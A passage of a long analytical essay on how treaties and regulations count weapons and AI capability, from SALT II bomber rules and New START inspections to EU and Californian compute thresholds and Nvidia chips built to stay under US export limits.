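Counting one-way missions would have created a bigger problem for the Americans. Since 1969 the Soviet Union had argued that any weapon able to reach the other side's homeland was strategic, which would include American fighter-bombers in Europe. The United States also had about 75 FB-111s, smaller bombers that it did not want to count. If it insisted on counting the Backfire, it could expect the Soviet Union to insist on counting these American aircraft.

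In March 1975 the American delegation nevertheless proposed listing the Backfire as a heavy bomber. Kissinger took two compromises to Moscow in January 1976. The first left out the 120 Backfires already built but counted all later ones. The second allowed 275 until 1982 in exchange for freedom to deploy some long-range cruise missiles at sea. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union still maintained that the Backfire was not strategic. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, thought American cruise missiles were far more important than the Backfire, and only the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to count it.

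### The assurances of 1979

SALT II named the Tupolev-95 and the Myasishchev as the Soviet heavy bombers and left out the Backfire. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a separate statement, printed in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. He described the Backfire as a medium-range bomber and said that the Soviet Union did not intend to give it intercontinental range. He also said that the Soviet Union would not enable the aircraft to strike the United States, whether by increasing its radius of action or by refuelling it in flight, and would not raise its production rate.

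The statement gave no figure for the rate. According to Croker, Carter asked for confirmation that it was 30 a year, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused to answer. The argument lasted until the next day, when Brezhnev gave in and confirmed the number. Carter also said that any significant improvement in range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurances. The Soviet side replied that American interpretations did not bind it, much as it had rejected the American definition of a "heavy" missile in 1972.

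Senate critics attacked these assurances more than the estimates. A draft report of the Armed Services Committee called the statement false, because in it the Soviet Union promised not to give the Backfire abilities that the bomber already had. The draft also objected that production could continue much as it would have without an agreement. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could build nearly 200 more Backfires before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. The Foreign Relations Committee rejected an amendment to count each Backfire as three quarters of a delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as half of one. The fractions resemble the naval yardstick of 1929, and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused them.

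The Backfire was probably a real borderline case, and the Soviet Union does not seem to have designed it to evade the count. It divided the aircraft roughly equally between its navy and its long-range air force, and based many of them to attack Europe and ships. It never built the tankers that regular missions to America would have needed. The aircraft's true range was below the 8,000 km that START later used to define a heavy bomber, although the US Air Force's estimate was well above it. The Soviet Union had also argued openly for years before SALT II was signed that the aircraft should not count.

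The written assurance deserves more suspicion because it left out the one-way mission that worried Jackson, though it was defensible if "intercontinental" meant a round trip, as the phrase "radius of action" suggests. The production promise was easier to check. American photo analysts estimated that the factory built 30.5 Backfires in the year to July 1983, so the Soviet Union seems to have kept very close to its promise. By 1984 it had 235 Backfires, while the outside experts Ford had commissioned to write an alternative assessment had predicted 500.

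START also excluded the Backfire. In a separate 1991 declaration, the Soviet Union promised to keep no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy.

### Cruise missiles under SALT II

Under SALT II, bombers equipped for ALCMs with a range of more than 600 km counted with MIRVed missiles toward the limit of 1,320. The treaty defined range as the distance the missile could fly before its fuel ran out. It made no exception for conventional warheads. Carter had wanted to exempt American conventional cruise missiles, but his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, pointed out that the United States could not be sure a "conventional" missile on a Soviet Backfire bomber was not nuclear.

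The shared limit was controversial at home. A 1976 press column, kept in the CIA's *Reckless Concession*, complained that the United States had deployed or planned 1,286 MIRVed missiles, which left room for only 34 bombers with cruise missiles. That figure assumed the United States would carry out all its plans. When it signed the treaty in 1979, it declared 1,046 MIRVed missile launchers and three bombers equipped for cruise missiles, so it had room for 271 more of either.

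Each of these bombers counted once toward the limit, however many missiles it carried. To restrain the number of missiles, the treaty capped each bomber of an existing type, such as the B-52, at 20 long-range cruise missiles, and capped the average across all cruise-missile bombers at 28. For this purpose, every bomber of a type counted as carrying the most that any bomber of that type could carry on one mission.

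The average did not affect a force of B-52s, which could not reach it, but it limited larger aircraft that either side might build later. Suppose the United States had 100 B-52s with 20 missiles each and wanted to add a new type of aircraft with 70. With 19 of them, it would have

(100 × 20) + (19 × 70) = 3,330 missiles

The limit for 119 aircraft would be 119 × 28 = 3,332 missiles, so a twentieth new aircraft would break it. Under this limit, the new aircraft could each carry far more than 28 missiles because the B-52s carried fewer.

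The treaty also banned the cheapest way of getting such an aircraft, which was to put missiles on an airliner. Only bombers, meaning types originally designed for bombs or missiles, could be converted into cruise-missile carriers. Each side could have up to 16 aircraft for testing the missiles, and these did not count towards the overall limit.

### Differences a satellite could see

The rules on types would have counted every aircraft that looked like a heavy bomber, including tankers and patrol aircraft. SALT II let a state exclude such versions if they had "functionally related observable differences". NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979) defines these as features, visible to the other side's national technical means, that show whether an aircraft can do the job of a heavy bomber or a cruise-missile carrier.

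The feature had to affect what the aircraft could do. A tanker painted white would be easy to recognize but could still drop bombs. Removing the bomb bay doors and sealing the opening would change its abilities, and a satellite might see the result. A state could reverse the work, but that would take time and the other side might notice.

The Soviet Union agreed to make such changes to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. The parties required no visible proof that the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, could not carry out a bomber's mission. They simply agreed that it was a different type from the Tupolev-95 bomber.

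They also accepted a weaker test for telling existing heavy bombers that carried cruise missiles from those that did not. Any externally visible difference was enough, whether or not it affected what the aircraft could do. The United States added rounded fairings to its cruise-missile B-52Gs where the wings met the fuselage. Soviet analysts could then count the modified aircraft, but the absence of a fairing did not prove that a B-52 was unable to carry the missiles. The rule relied on each side marking its aircraft honestly. This risk was reasonable while the treaty counted aircraft in the hundreds, because a few mislabelled bombers would not have changed the balance much.

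### START's discount

START limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carried them, so the negotiators had to decide how many warheads to attribute to each bomber. They deliberately chose numbers below what the aircraft could carry. The following rules for long-range nuclear ALCMs (those with a range above 600 km) come from Article III, and the upper limits on loads come from Article V.

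| Heavy bomber | Warheads counted for each | Most long-range nuclear ALCMs allowed on each |
|---|---|---|
| American, with these missiles, up to 150 aircraft | 10 | 20 |
| Soviet, with these missiles, up to 180 aircraft | 8 | 16 |
| Further aircraft with these missiles | As many as the aircraft is equipped for | 20 American, 16 Soviet |
| Nuclear-armed, without these missiles | 1 | None |

A bomber in the last row could carry a full load of nuclear bombs and short-range missiles and still count as one warhead.

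Take an American force of 100 bombers equipped for 20 long-range cruise missiles each, and another 50 that can each carry 16 nuclear bombs. Together they could carry

(100 × 20) + (50 × 16) = 2,800 weapons

Under START they counted as

(100 × 10) + (50 × 1) = 1,050 warheads

The treaty would have counted 37.5 percent of the possible load. It counted half of the cruise missiles but only one in sixteen of the bombs. The larger discount for bombs gave each side a reason to keep bombers that had to fly over their targets, where air defences could shoot at them.

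The reduced count for cruise missiles applied only up to a set number of aircraft. A force of 150 American bombers with 20 missiles each counted as 1,500 warheads, or 10 per bomber. A country could still build more bombers, but every missile on them counted, so the next American bomber added 20 warheads.

In practice, START also reserved part of its total for bombers. It allowed 6,000 attributed warheads, but no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. If the United States used all 4,900, it had 1,100 left, enough for 110 cruise-missile bombers that could carry 2,200 missiles. Its treaty total would be 6,000, but it could deliver 7,100 weapons. START's designers wanted this result because they preferred bombers to ballistic missiles.

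### New START's single warhead

New START dropped the distinction between bombs and cruise missiles. It counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead towards a limit of 1,550. The force in the example above would therefore count as 150 warheads, about 5 percent of what it could carry. Each bomber also used one of the 700 places the treaty allowed for deployed missiles and bombers, so a larger bomber force left room for fewer missiles. Bombers converted to carry only conventional weapons did not count.

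The main argument for a discount is that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack. A ballistic missile can travel between continents in about half an hour. A bomber takes many hours, its government can recall it on the way, and fighters or anti-aircraft missiles may shoot it down. Counting a bomb on a B-52 the same as a warhead on an ICBM would overstate the threat to the other side's silos, the threat that worried negotiators most.

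The argument about air defence was stronger for American bombers than for Soviet ones. American crews would have had to get through extensive Soviet defences, but Senate staff told Croker that the United States had no serious defences, and that this made the Backfire more threatening as a follow-up to a missile attack. Cruise missiles weakened the argument for both sides, because they are small and can approach at low altitude. START's counting rules reflected this by counting cruise-missile bombers at about half their capacity. New START's rules did not reflect it, although all the Russian heavy bombers and the American B-52s carried cruise missiles.

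A more practical reason was that loads were hard to check, since Russia had kept inspectors out of the storage bunkers and the aircraft normally stood empty. Counting one warhead per bomber at least gave both sides a number they could apply without arguing, and it meant that each bomber still added to the warhead total.

But a low count also lets a country reduce its treaty total without reducing its arsenal. If a country takes 30 warheads off its missiles and assigns 30 more bombs to bombers it already has, its total under New START falls by 30, although it has as many usable weapons as before. The change might still make a surprise attack less likely.

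Both governments had agreed to the undercount and knew roughly what it left out, so neither was evading the rule. The public was more likely to be misled, because a limit of 1,550 "warheads" sounds like a limit on weapons, and the treaty allowed each side several hundred more.

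## 1987–2026: what inspection changed

Until the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's nuclear weapons from a distance. The INF treaty of December 1987 let inspectors onto the missile bases. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed about 2,700 of them. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction and returned at short notice to look for any banned missiles that remained.

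Inspectors also monitored one factory in each country from outside. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Satellite images could not have shown which of the two missiles was leaving in a closed canister.

START took over these methods in 1991 and added to them. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes a fence around the whole Votkinsk plant, with a single gate where any vehicle big enough to carry a missile's first stage was weighed and measured. The parties exchanged lists of their weapons and locations, recorded the serial numbers of mobile missiles and held exhibitions, where one side displayed a weapon for the other to measure. They also agreed not to encrypt the signals from test flights, a practice that had caused so much trouble over the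 SS-25.

New START, in force from February 2011, dropped American monitoring of the missile factory at Votkinsk, partly because Russia was by then adding fewer than ten missiles a year. It instead required serial numbers on every missile and bomber, and 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory.

Because the lists named each site, a spare missile anywhere else was a violation in itself, and the other side could prove cheating by finding one missile instead of counting them all. Measurement also became routine. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors measure each dimension at least twice and accept an average within 3 percent of the declared figure. The *Bismarck* would have failed this check, since its true draught was 10 percent more than Germany had notified.

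### Counting the warheads on one missile

New START allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases, and up to eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. Its annex sets out how inspectors count the warheads on a missile.

The inspectors land at an agreed airport and have four hours to name the base they want to inspect. Within an hour of hearing the name, the host must stop anyone from taking a missile away, opening a closed silo, or starting to put reentry vehicles on a missile or take them off.

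At the base, the inspectors choose a missile only after the host has told them how many warheads each missile there carries. If the chosen missile is in a silo, they use a satellite receiver to check the silo's position against the declared coordinates, so the host cannot take them to a different silo. They then watch the upper edge of the silo, normally from no more than 50 metres away. The host must show them that no vehicle entering or leaving the area is carrying a reentry vehicle.

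The host may take off the missile's front section and prepare it out of sight, and may cover each reentry vehicle to hide its design. Inspectors can measure a rigid cover before it goes on. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away and count the reentry vehicles. Afterwards, inspectors can search the vehicle or room for anything left behind.

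Covers had already caused disputes under START, because a badly fitting one might hide an extra warhead. In February 2005 the US Government held a three-day demonstration at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia to settle doubts about the Trident II missile, and added a measuring device to later inspections. The Russian cover for the SS-25 raised a similar problem, and the US Government recorded that Russia would allow extra measurements, visual checks and seals.

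The host may also claim that one of the covered objects is not a warhead, and may use a neutron counter to prove it, since the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The inspectors first agree the average background count, *B*. The object passes if its own average count is no higher than

*B* + 4√*B*

A background of 100 counts typically varies at random by about its square root, which is 10. The threshold is four times that amount above the background, or 100 + 4 × 10 = 140, so a harmless object would very seldom reach it.

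### What ten missiles a year can show

With ten inspections a year, inspectors could open ten missiles out of several hundred. The host supplied the warhead counts for the rest, but it had to declare a count for each missile before it knew which one the inspectors would pick.

Suppose a share *p* of the missiles carries more warheads than declared. The chance that *n* random picks find at least one of them is

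1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a force of 400 missiles, this gives:

| Missiles with extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year (10 picks) | In five years (50 picks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 40 | 65 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 100 | 94 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

A careful cheat would put the extra warheads on as few missiles as possible. Forty extra warheads, spread one to a missile, have a 65 percent chance of discovery within a year. With five extra on each of eight missiles, the chance drops to 18 percent. But 40 warheads are less than 3 percent of the treaty limit of 1,550. Hiding 400 at five to a missile would take 80 missiles, and the chance of discovery would rise to 89 percent.

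These figures assume that every missile is equally likely to be picked, but real inspectors choose a base first and can follow up a suspicion. The figures still show why inspection deters large frauds much better than small ones. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the negotiations, told the Senate that each side would know the other had a good chance of finding discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

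### Attributed warheads and loaded ones

START had required less of its inspectors. It assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, usually the largest number that type had carried in a test, and multiplied it by the number of launchers. This extended SALT II's type rule from a yes or no to a number. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains, an inspector only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type.

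A country could evade such a rule by testing a new missile with one warhead and later deploying it with several. START therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new types. Under the treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, this minimum is 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. If a missile can throw 1,000 kg and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 90 kg, then 400 ÷ 90 = 4.4, and the missile counts as four warheads even if it has only flown with one.

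The attributed numbers could also be far too high. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. Under START, each submarine still counted as carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads each, so the U.S. total included 768 warheads that the submarines did not carry.

Under START, a party could lower the number of warheads counted for a missile type by "downloading", or removing the same number of warheads from every missile of that type at a land base or on all the submarines based on one ocean. Article III capped the total reduction at 1,250 warheads. If a missile lost more than two warheads, the party had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

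New START dropped all this and counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. A country could change the number on any missile at any time, as long as it declared the change. This count was more accurate for a given day, but it left out the warheads a country could add later. The United States now keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each. If each carried three, the most it carried in service, there would be 800 more warheads.

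Under START, a country that wanted to cheat had to load more warheads on a missile than the treaty counted for its type, or wait and put back warheads it had removed. New START allowed many more empty warhead places on missiles. It also made a false declaration easier to attempt, because two identical missiles could truthfully be declared with different numbers of warheads. It relied on inspectors far more heavily than START had.

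### Tanks beyond the Urals

Inspection could do little about disagreements over what a treaty covered. In November 1990 the countries of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains.

In the two years before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of these weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty would not count them. This was lawful, because no limit yet applied and the treaty never covered Asia. Moscow said it was withdrawing forces from Europe and re-equipping units in the east. Western governments replied that the treaty was supposed to get rid of the weapons.

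The Soviet Union had also transferred several army divisions to the navy as coastal defence troops. It then left their equipment, and that of the naval infantry, out of its treaty totals, arguing that the negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces. All the other signatories rejected this, since the treaty counted every tank of a listed type in the area, whoever owned it. The Soviet Union was clearly exploiting the definition, and its reading seems weak, because the mandate could exclude warships without exempting army tanks transferred to the navy.

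The tanks were no secret, so more inspectors would not have helped. The other parties had better leverage because they could delay ratification. In June 1991 Moscow promised to offset the naval equipment with equivalent cuts elsewhere, and to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved beyond the Urals.

### The RS-26 and the 9M729

The INF treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test. In May 2012 Russia fired the RS-26 about 5,800 km, from Plesetsk to Kamchatka. That distance made it an ICBM, which the treaty did not ban. Later tests covered only about 2,000 km, well inside the banned range.

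Russia said that the RS-26 was an ICBM and that nothing prevented it from testing one over a shorter distance. In its 2017 compliance report, the US government also called the RS-26 an ICBM and distinguished it from the missile that was the subject of its complaint. Russia had exploited the definition lawfully. A rule that judged a type by its best performance usually counted against the owner, but here one long flight exempted the whole type from a ban.

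The suspicion about the RS-26's purpose was reasonable, though. In November 2024, five years after the INF treaty ended, Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said the missile's design was based on the RS-26.

The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in its July 2014 compliance report, over a ground-launched cruise missile that it later named as the 9M729. The treaty let a party test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had used this rule to hide the violation. By his account, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test looked legal alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

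Russia denied violating the treaty. In January 2019 it showed foreign attachés a launcher and a missile canister and gave the missile's range as 480 km, slightly less than that of the older missile it was based on. It attributed the shorter range to a heavier warhead. The United States did not attend, arguing that a display could not establish how far the missile could fly. This was correct, because a canister doesn't show how much fuel is inside or how fast the engine burns it.

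Russia also charged that American missile-defence sites in Europe violated the treaty because they used a launcher that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test made the Russian charge more plausible but did not prove it.

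If the American account is correct, the 480 km figure was a false declaration and the missile violated the INF Treaty. The evidence has since become stronger. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed to Reuters that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. Another senior Ukrainian official, whom Reuters did not name, said that Russia had fired it 23 times since August, and a Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 km. INF inspections ended in 2001. Even if they had continued, they would probably have missed the 9M729, because they concentrated on declared sites and the old missiles.

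### Submarine tubes and bombers

Russia's main complaint under New START was about American conversions. The United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines and converted 30 operational B-52s to carry only conventional weapons. The disabled tubes and converted bombers no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. Russia said it could not confirm that the changes permanently prevented the tubes from launching Trident missiles or the bombers from carrying nuclear weapons.

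The numbers were large enough to matter. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in total from 2018 to 2021, which was the treaty limit. If the converted ones still counted, the total would have been

800 + (14 × 4) + 30 = 886

START would have required the United States to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine. New START let it instead remove the hatches and any gas generators that push the missile out. A party could also devise its own method, which it might have to demonstrate, but the other party had no right to demand changes. Up to five inspectors could then look into a converted tube to confirm that it still could not launch a missile.

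Washington insisted that its procedures met the treaty's terms, and the text supports that claim. At most, Washington exploited the definition, and Russia had signed the provision that allowed it to. But Russia's concern about permanence was fair, because inspectors could confirm that a tube was out of use on the day they looked, though not how many weeks a shipyard would need to restore it. Russia dropped its demand for a solution and agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty.

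The question has become practical since the treaty lapsed. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to add stored warheads and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons. Mamrov (2026) reported his remarks in *Гатилов* for the Russian state broadcaster. Gatilov had good reason to present American plans in the worst light, but he also said Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads.

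### Limits without inspectors

The parties agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and never restarted them. In 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access, and called off a November meeting of the treaty's commission in Egypt, the Association reports. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in noncompliance.

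The next month, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms control talks include British and French forces. Russia stopped sending data but said it would keep to the limits. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid. By June the United States was withholding its own data and notifications.

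In the American view, these were open violations. They fit none of the four kinds of conduct, because Russia stopped reporting its warheads rather than misreporting them.

The effect on the count was close to what the sampling arithmetic predicts. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but said Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

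That is only a suspicion that Russia exceeded the limit. NTI notes that the United States could not confirm, in three consecutive reports, that Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout the year. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control specialists, had expected each side to become less sure about warheads, though still able to count missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well with its own satellites. It also pointed out that Russia could have pursued its complaint about conversions if it had returned to the treaty.

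### Since 5 February 2026

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned Congress around that time that Russia might win a race to load more warheads if the United States began one.

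Two days after New START expired, the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, later said he knew of no such understanding, according to the Antiwar.com article *State Department Official*. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as Washington did. Such a promise is hard to rely on when neither side can count the other's loaded warheads.

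The six months passed without a new agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better treaty that included China, that the two governments were not talking, and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

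On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

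As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the long-range nuclear forces of the United States or Russia. Neither government has to report its warheads or admit inspectors, and neither would break a treaty by loading more than 1,550 of them.

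## 2022–2026: indirect measures of AI capability under pressure

In October 2022, four months before Russia suspended New START, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of computer chips that exceeded a set level of performance. The European Union and several American states have since set thresholds for AI models, mostly measured in training compute. Like the naval treaties, these rules rely on indirect indicators.

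Developers train a language model by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers it contains. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and the research group Epoch AI calls training compute "a useful proxy for their capabilities". Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely.

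| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Presumed to be a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Counts as a "frontier model" |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Counts as a frontier model |
| Draft treaty, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above the lower line, a ban above the higher |
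| US chip export rules | Performance of each chip | Seller needs a licence |

Only the draft treaty, written by a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, would cap the size of a model. The laws instead impose duties on developers of large models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each such model it releases and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

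The lowest European compute threshold rose tenfold during drafting. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an early working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines set the threshold at 10^23, which the Commission associated with models of about a billion parameters.

### What counts as training compute

Negotiators could use tonnage only after they had defined a ton. Training compute has a similar problem because there are several ways to calculate it, and few people outside a company can observe it.

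The European Commission (2025) describes two methods for estimating training computation in an annex to its guidelines. The first multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The second uses the model's size and the amount of training data. For an ordinary language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one).

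DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to try both. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the second method gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek also reported about 2.79 million hours of chip time. The chips could perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If they reached 40 percent of that, a common assumption, the first method gives

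2.79 million × 3,600 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^24

The chips' top speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. An outsider who used that speed and the same 40 percent would get 8 × 10^24. All three estimates are below 10^25, but a somewhat larger model could be above or below that threshold depending on the method.

The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer honestly believes is within 30 percent of the true figure. The *Bismarck*'s 19 percent discrepancy would have fallen within that margin, though Germany knew its figure was false. An error of this size does less harm with training compute than it did with battleships, because 30 percent more compute usually improves a model only slightly.

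A larger question is which operations to include in the total. After the main training run, developers usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They may also train on synthetic data, which is text produced by another model.

| Activity | EU AI Act and guidelines | California's SB 53 |
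|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, as a way of enhancing capability before release | Counts, by name |
| Producing synthetic data | Counts, by name | Not mentioned |
| Modifying an existing model | Presumed to make a new model above one third of the original compute | The developer's modifications add to the original run |

California's law does not specify whether computing used to generate synthetic data counts, much as the 1922 treaty did not specify how many shells to count. The law includes "computing for the original training run", and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that covers generating the training text. The European rule is less ambiguous because the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that add to the total. No developer is publicly known to have exploited the ambiguity in the Californian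 wording.

Rules for modified models must define how much change makes a model new. SALT II's negotiators had the same problem with missiles, and the treaty counted a missile as a new type if its size or weight changed by more than 5 percent. The European threshold, one third of the original model's training compute, is much looser. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold and admits that it is hard to apply when only the original developer knows the original compute. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, used a similar proportion. The California Assembly's analysis lists its main threshold as 10^26 operations and its threshold for fine-tuning a covered model as 3 × 10^25.

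SB 53 sets no separate threshold for fine-tuned models. Its definition of a "frontier model" counts the compute of the original training run, so a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model would seem to have made one. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The small company has not, so it is probably not covered.

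New York's legislature tried to cover another route, distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Its RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, included distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million.

The American laws also count every operation equally, regardless of the length of the numbers it uses. But the export rules for chips multiply operations by that length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches to shorter numbers can perform more operations with the same chips in the same time, so its count under the laws rises even if the model gets no better. Unlike an evasion, this makes the developer look more powerful than it is.

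SB 53 does not count the compute a company uses on experiments to find better training methods, or the compute a finished model uses to work through a problem at length. Both can make AI systems more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026) propose instead counting everything a company does to improve capabilities. They expect companies to relabel work to keep it out of this total, and say they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. No law uses their definition, so this relabelling has not yet happened.

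There is also no public evidence that a developer has falsely declared its compute or stopped just short of a legal threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it, but this is weak reassurance because there is little to check. The reports that SB 53 requires must list a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. By contrast, the naval powers that signed the 1922 treaty had to tell each other the displacement of each new battleship.

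### Chips built to the export limits

Chips are the clearest case of building to the limit. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, produced several for China that stayed below the American limits.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Processing performance was calculated as trillions of operations a second times the length of the numbers in bits. The data exchange rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and these must constantly share their results.

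| Chip | Processing performance | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a link speed exactly at the threshold. Within weeks the company offered the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a slower link. The H800 followed in 2023. Its processing performance was more than three times the rule's threshold, but the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so its slower link exempted it from the licence requirement.

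The slow link was a handicap, but engineers could partly work around it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while they exchanged data.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links. It now required a licence for any chip with a performance of 4,800 or more, and for many weaker ones depending on their performance density, which is performance per square millimetre of silicon. The density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each fell below the limit. For a chip with a density between 1.6 and 3.2, the restrictions began at a performance of 2,400.

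Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368, 1.3 percent below that line. Dividing this by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. A chip with a density of 3.2 needed a licence if its performance was 1,600 or more, so the H20 narrowly passed both tests. Nvidia could aim much closer to the limit than the designers of the first American treaty cruisers, because a chip's rated speed is easier to control than a ship's weight.

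Since the rule no longer counted the link's speed, Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes a second. The rule had never counted memory speed, and Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, so it was much worse for training. But a trained model has to read its parameters from memory again for each token it generates, so memory speed often limits how fast it can produce an answer. For some of this work, the H20 could be faster than the H100.

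All of this was lawful, and Nvidia published the specifications. But in December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said of any chip redesigned around a particular line to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, when the government began requiring one for it and for other chips that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. In July the government said it would grant these licences.

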